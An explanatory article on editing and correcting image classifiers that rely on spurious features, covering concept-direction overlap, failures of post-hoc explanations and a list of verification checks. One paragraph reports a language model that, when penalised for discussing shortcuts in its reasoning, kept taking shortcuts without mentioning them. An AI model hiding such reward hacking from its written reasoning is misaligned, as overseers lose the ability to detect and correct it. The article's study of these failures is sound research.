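In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images activated the spurious neurons more and the core neurons less. For example, the network called a fireboat an airship, apparently because of what looked like a cloudy sky. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, so the spurious neurons helped tell real members of the class from false ones. In the other 223 classes, the activation of both kinds of neuron differed in the same direction, so this comparison can't separate their roles.

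These averages over images don't show what would happen if someone switched the neurons off. They do show that "spurious" is a judgement about what belongs to a class, not a measure of harm. In 15 classes, people judged all five of the most important neurons to be spurious. Removing all five would take away the network's strongest evidence for the class without supplying anything better.

### When concept directions overlap

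Removing a feature can also do harm when its direction in activation space overlaps with that of a useful feature. P-ClArC projects out an artefact's direction, but Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found in *Reactive Model Correction* that images without the artefact also vary along it, contrary to the method's assumption. In a network that classifies skin lesions, the direction for light reflections was also activated by pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis.

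Suppose clean images have an average position of 0.5 along this direction, and a photograph of a lesion with a white patch is at 2.0. P-ClArC moves the photograph to 0.5. If each increase of 1.0 along the direction adds 1.0 to the logit of the correct diagnosis, the edit lowers that logit by 1.5, even though the photograph contains no reflection.

Bareeva and colleagues suppressed three artefacts in the lesion classifiers: reflections, plasters and pen marks on the skin. They then tried applying the correction only if an artefact seemed to be present and the network had predicted a class associated with it. The table shows accuracy on test images without artefacts:

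| Network | No correction | Correction on every image | Conditional correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| VGG-16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |

The condition prevented nearly all of the damage. The problem was worse in a dataset of artificial birds with ten classes and ten artefacts, where correcting every image reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%, which is below chance. The condition restored that accuracy completely.

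The conditional correction can miss artefacts. When the researchers added a reflection to every lesion photograph, VGG-16's accuracy was 20.1% without correction, 27.4% with the conditional correction and 56.8% with the correction applied to every image. The condition also does not remove the overlap, so correcting an image that does contain an artefact can still remove useful information. On artificial birds with artefacts, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 1.5% even under the strictest condition.

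### Whether people notice an unknown cue

All the edits above start with a feature that somebody already suspects. Yan and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia classifier in which a neuron labelled "lung opacity" actually responds to a hospital's markings on the X-ray. A doctor who trusts the label has no reason to look for the markings.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations in this more realistic situation. They trained networks that verifiably relied on artefacts planted in the data, then assessed whether heatmaps, concept vectors and rankings of the most influential training images would reveal an artefact to someone who did not know about it. All three were ineffective, especially for artefacts that don't stand out, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes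 made a network appear to depend on an artefact when it did not.

Concept vectors require someone to collect examples of the concept first, but nobody collects images with blurred backgrounds to test a classifier unless they already suspect that blur matters. A fixed concept set that doesn't include blur would also miss its effect.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on the same problem and argues that some may be effective at detecting unknown artefacts. But even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a person still has to notice it and interpret it correctly.

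Studies with people provide little evidence about that last step. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked concepts as spurious in six debugging sessions, which covered two datasets and two kinds of model. Like the participants in the earlier study of post-hoc bottlenecks, they knew their task was to find bad concepts. A doctor using a classifier isn't told to look for them and may have no training in machine learning. A better test would be to show people explanations of several classifiers, only some of them faulty, and ask which classifiers they would use.

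*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes a way to find candidate concepts without a person having to suspect them first. It uses a model that represents images and words in the same space, and starts each class's weights at the position of the class name. After training, it looks for words that the weights have moved towards but that are unrelated to the class's definition. For example, the weights for a landbird might have moved towards "forest". This can work even if every landbird in the data is in a forest, in which case the classifier's errors would not reveal whether it relies on the background. The method can only find concepts that are on the list of words it searches, and someone would still have to test edited images to confirm that the classifier uses them.

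### Changing the explanation and not the behaviour

Readouts such as heatmaps, gradients and probes are easier to measure than behaviour on new images, so people often use them to judge a correction. A correction can improve the readout without changing the behaviour. Bareeva and colleagues did not design their experiment to test this, but their data contain a clear example.

The researchers added a green box to some training images of one kind of artificial bird and labelled those images as the other kind, so the networks learned to predict the second kind whenever they saw the box. The correction was meant to stop the networks from relying on the box. The second column of the table shows the share of a heatmap's total relevance that falls on the box.

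| Network and correction | Heatmap share on the artefact | Accuracy with the box | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, none | 28.6% | 12.1% | 98.8% |
| ResNet-18, every image | 17.9% | 100% | 40.1% |
| VGG-16, none | 22.7% | 27.3% | 98.8% |
| VGG-16, every image | 11.8% | 0% | 59.9% |
| VGG-16, only if the second kind is predicted | 11.3% | 27.3% | 98.8% |

In the last row, the heatmap share has halved, but both accuracies are the same as without any correction. The network still misclassified nearly three quarters of the images with a box, although someone who looked only at heatmaps would conclude that it now relied much less on the box. The share fell about as much in two other cases where the accuracies were different. Correcting every image halved it in VGG-16, which then misclassified every image with a box. In ResNet-18, a similar fall came with 100% accuracy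 on images with a box but poor accuracy on clean ones.

A training penalty could create the same gap by rewarding the network for a better readout. A gradient measures only how the output responds to a tiny change. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 without a timestamp and 3 with one, and the class score is 0 for activations below 1, 1 for activations above 2, and rises steadily in between. The gradient is zero at both 0 and 3, so a gradient penalty is zero for every training image, but adding a timestamp still raises the score by 1. A penalty along a misaligned concept vector can fail similarly.

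There is less evidence of this in trained classifiers. Singla and colleagues penalised a ResNet-50's gradients outside the core region, then measured how much the network relied on core regions, correcting for its general tolerance of noise. It scored 0.633, compared with 0.624 for ordinary training, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. The penalty therefore had little effect on this reliance, but without the size of the gradients before and after, it is unclear whether the network satisfied the penalty in some other way. A penalty did work in RR-ClArC, where it greatly improved accuracy on images with artefacts, a direct measure of behaviour.

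*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a parallel case in a language model. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Checks before relying on an edit

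These failures call for the following checks:

1. **Control the probe images.** Whoever relies on a label should choose the images or verify their origin, then repeat the labelling with resampled and slightly noisy copies. If several labels keep appearing, report all of them.
2. **Vary the comparison images for a concept vector.** Also add the concept to some images and confirm that their activations move in the vector's direction.
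3. **Compare the edit with alternatives.** Make an edit of the same size to equally active neurons that lack the label, and try the intended edit in other layers. Remove neurons in groups as well as singly, since redundant neurons can hide an effect.
4. **Measure accuracy for each class, with and without the feature.** The average can hide serious damage to a class for which the feature is core. Include images that resemble the artefact, such as pale skin in the case of reflections.
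5. **Judge the result by behaviour.** Add the feature to new images and remove it from others, then see whether the predictions change. The quantity that the edit or penalty was designed to improve does not count as evidence.
6. **Search for cues that nobody has named.** Blur backgrounds, crop borders and use images from another source. An edit that removes one shortcut may leave the classifier dependent on another.
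7. **Repeat the checks after any further training.** Search the whole network for the concept, because it may have moved to neurons that previously had a different label.

The fifth check matters most for an engineer who only needs the classifier to stop using a timestamp. If predictions no longer change when a timestamp appears, and accuracy holds up in every class, the edit has worked even if the neuron's label was wrong. Someone who wants to present the label as the reason for a prediction also needs the first three checks.
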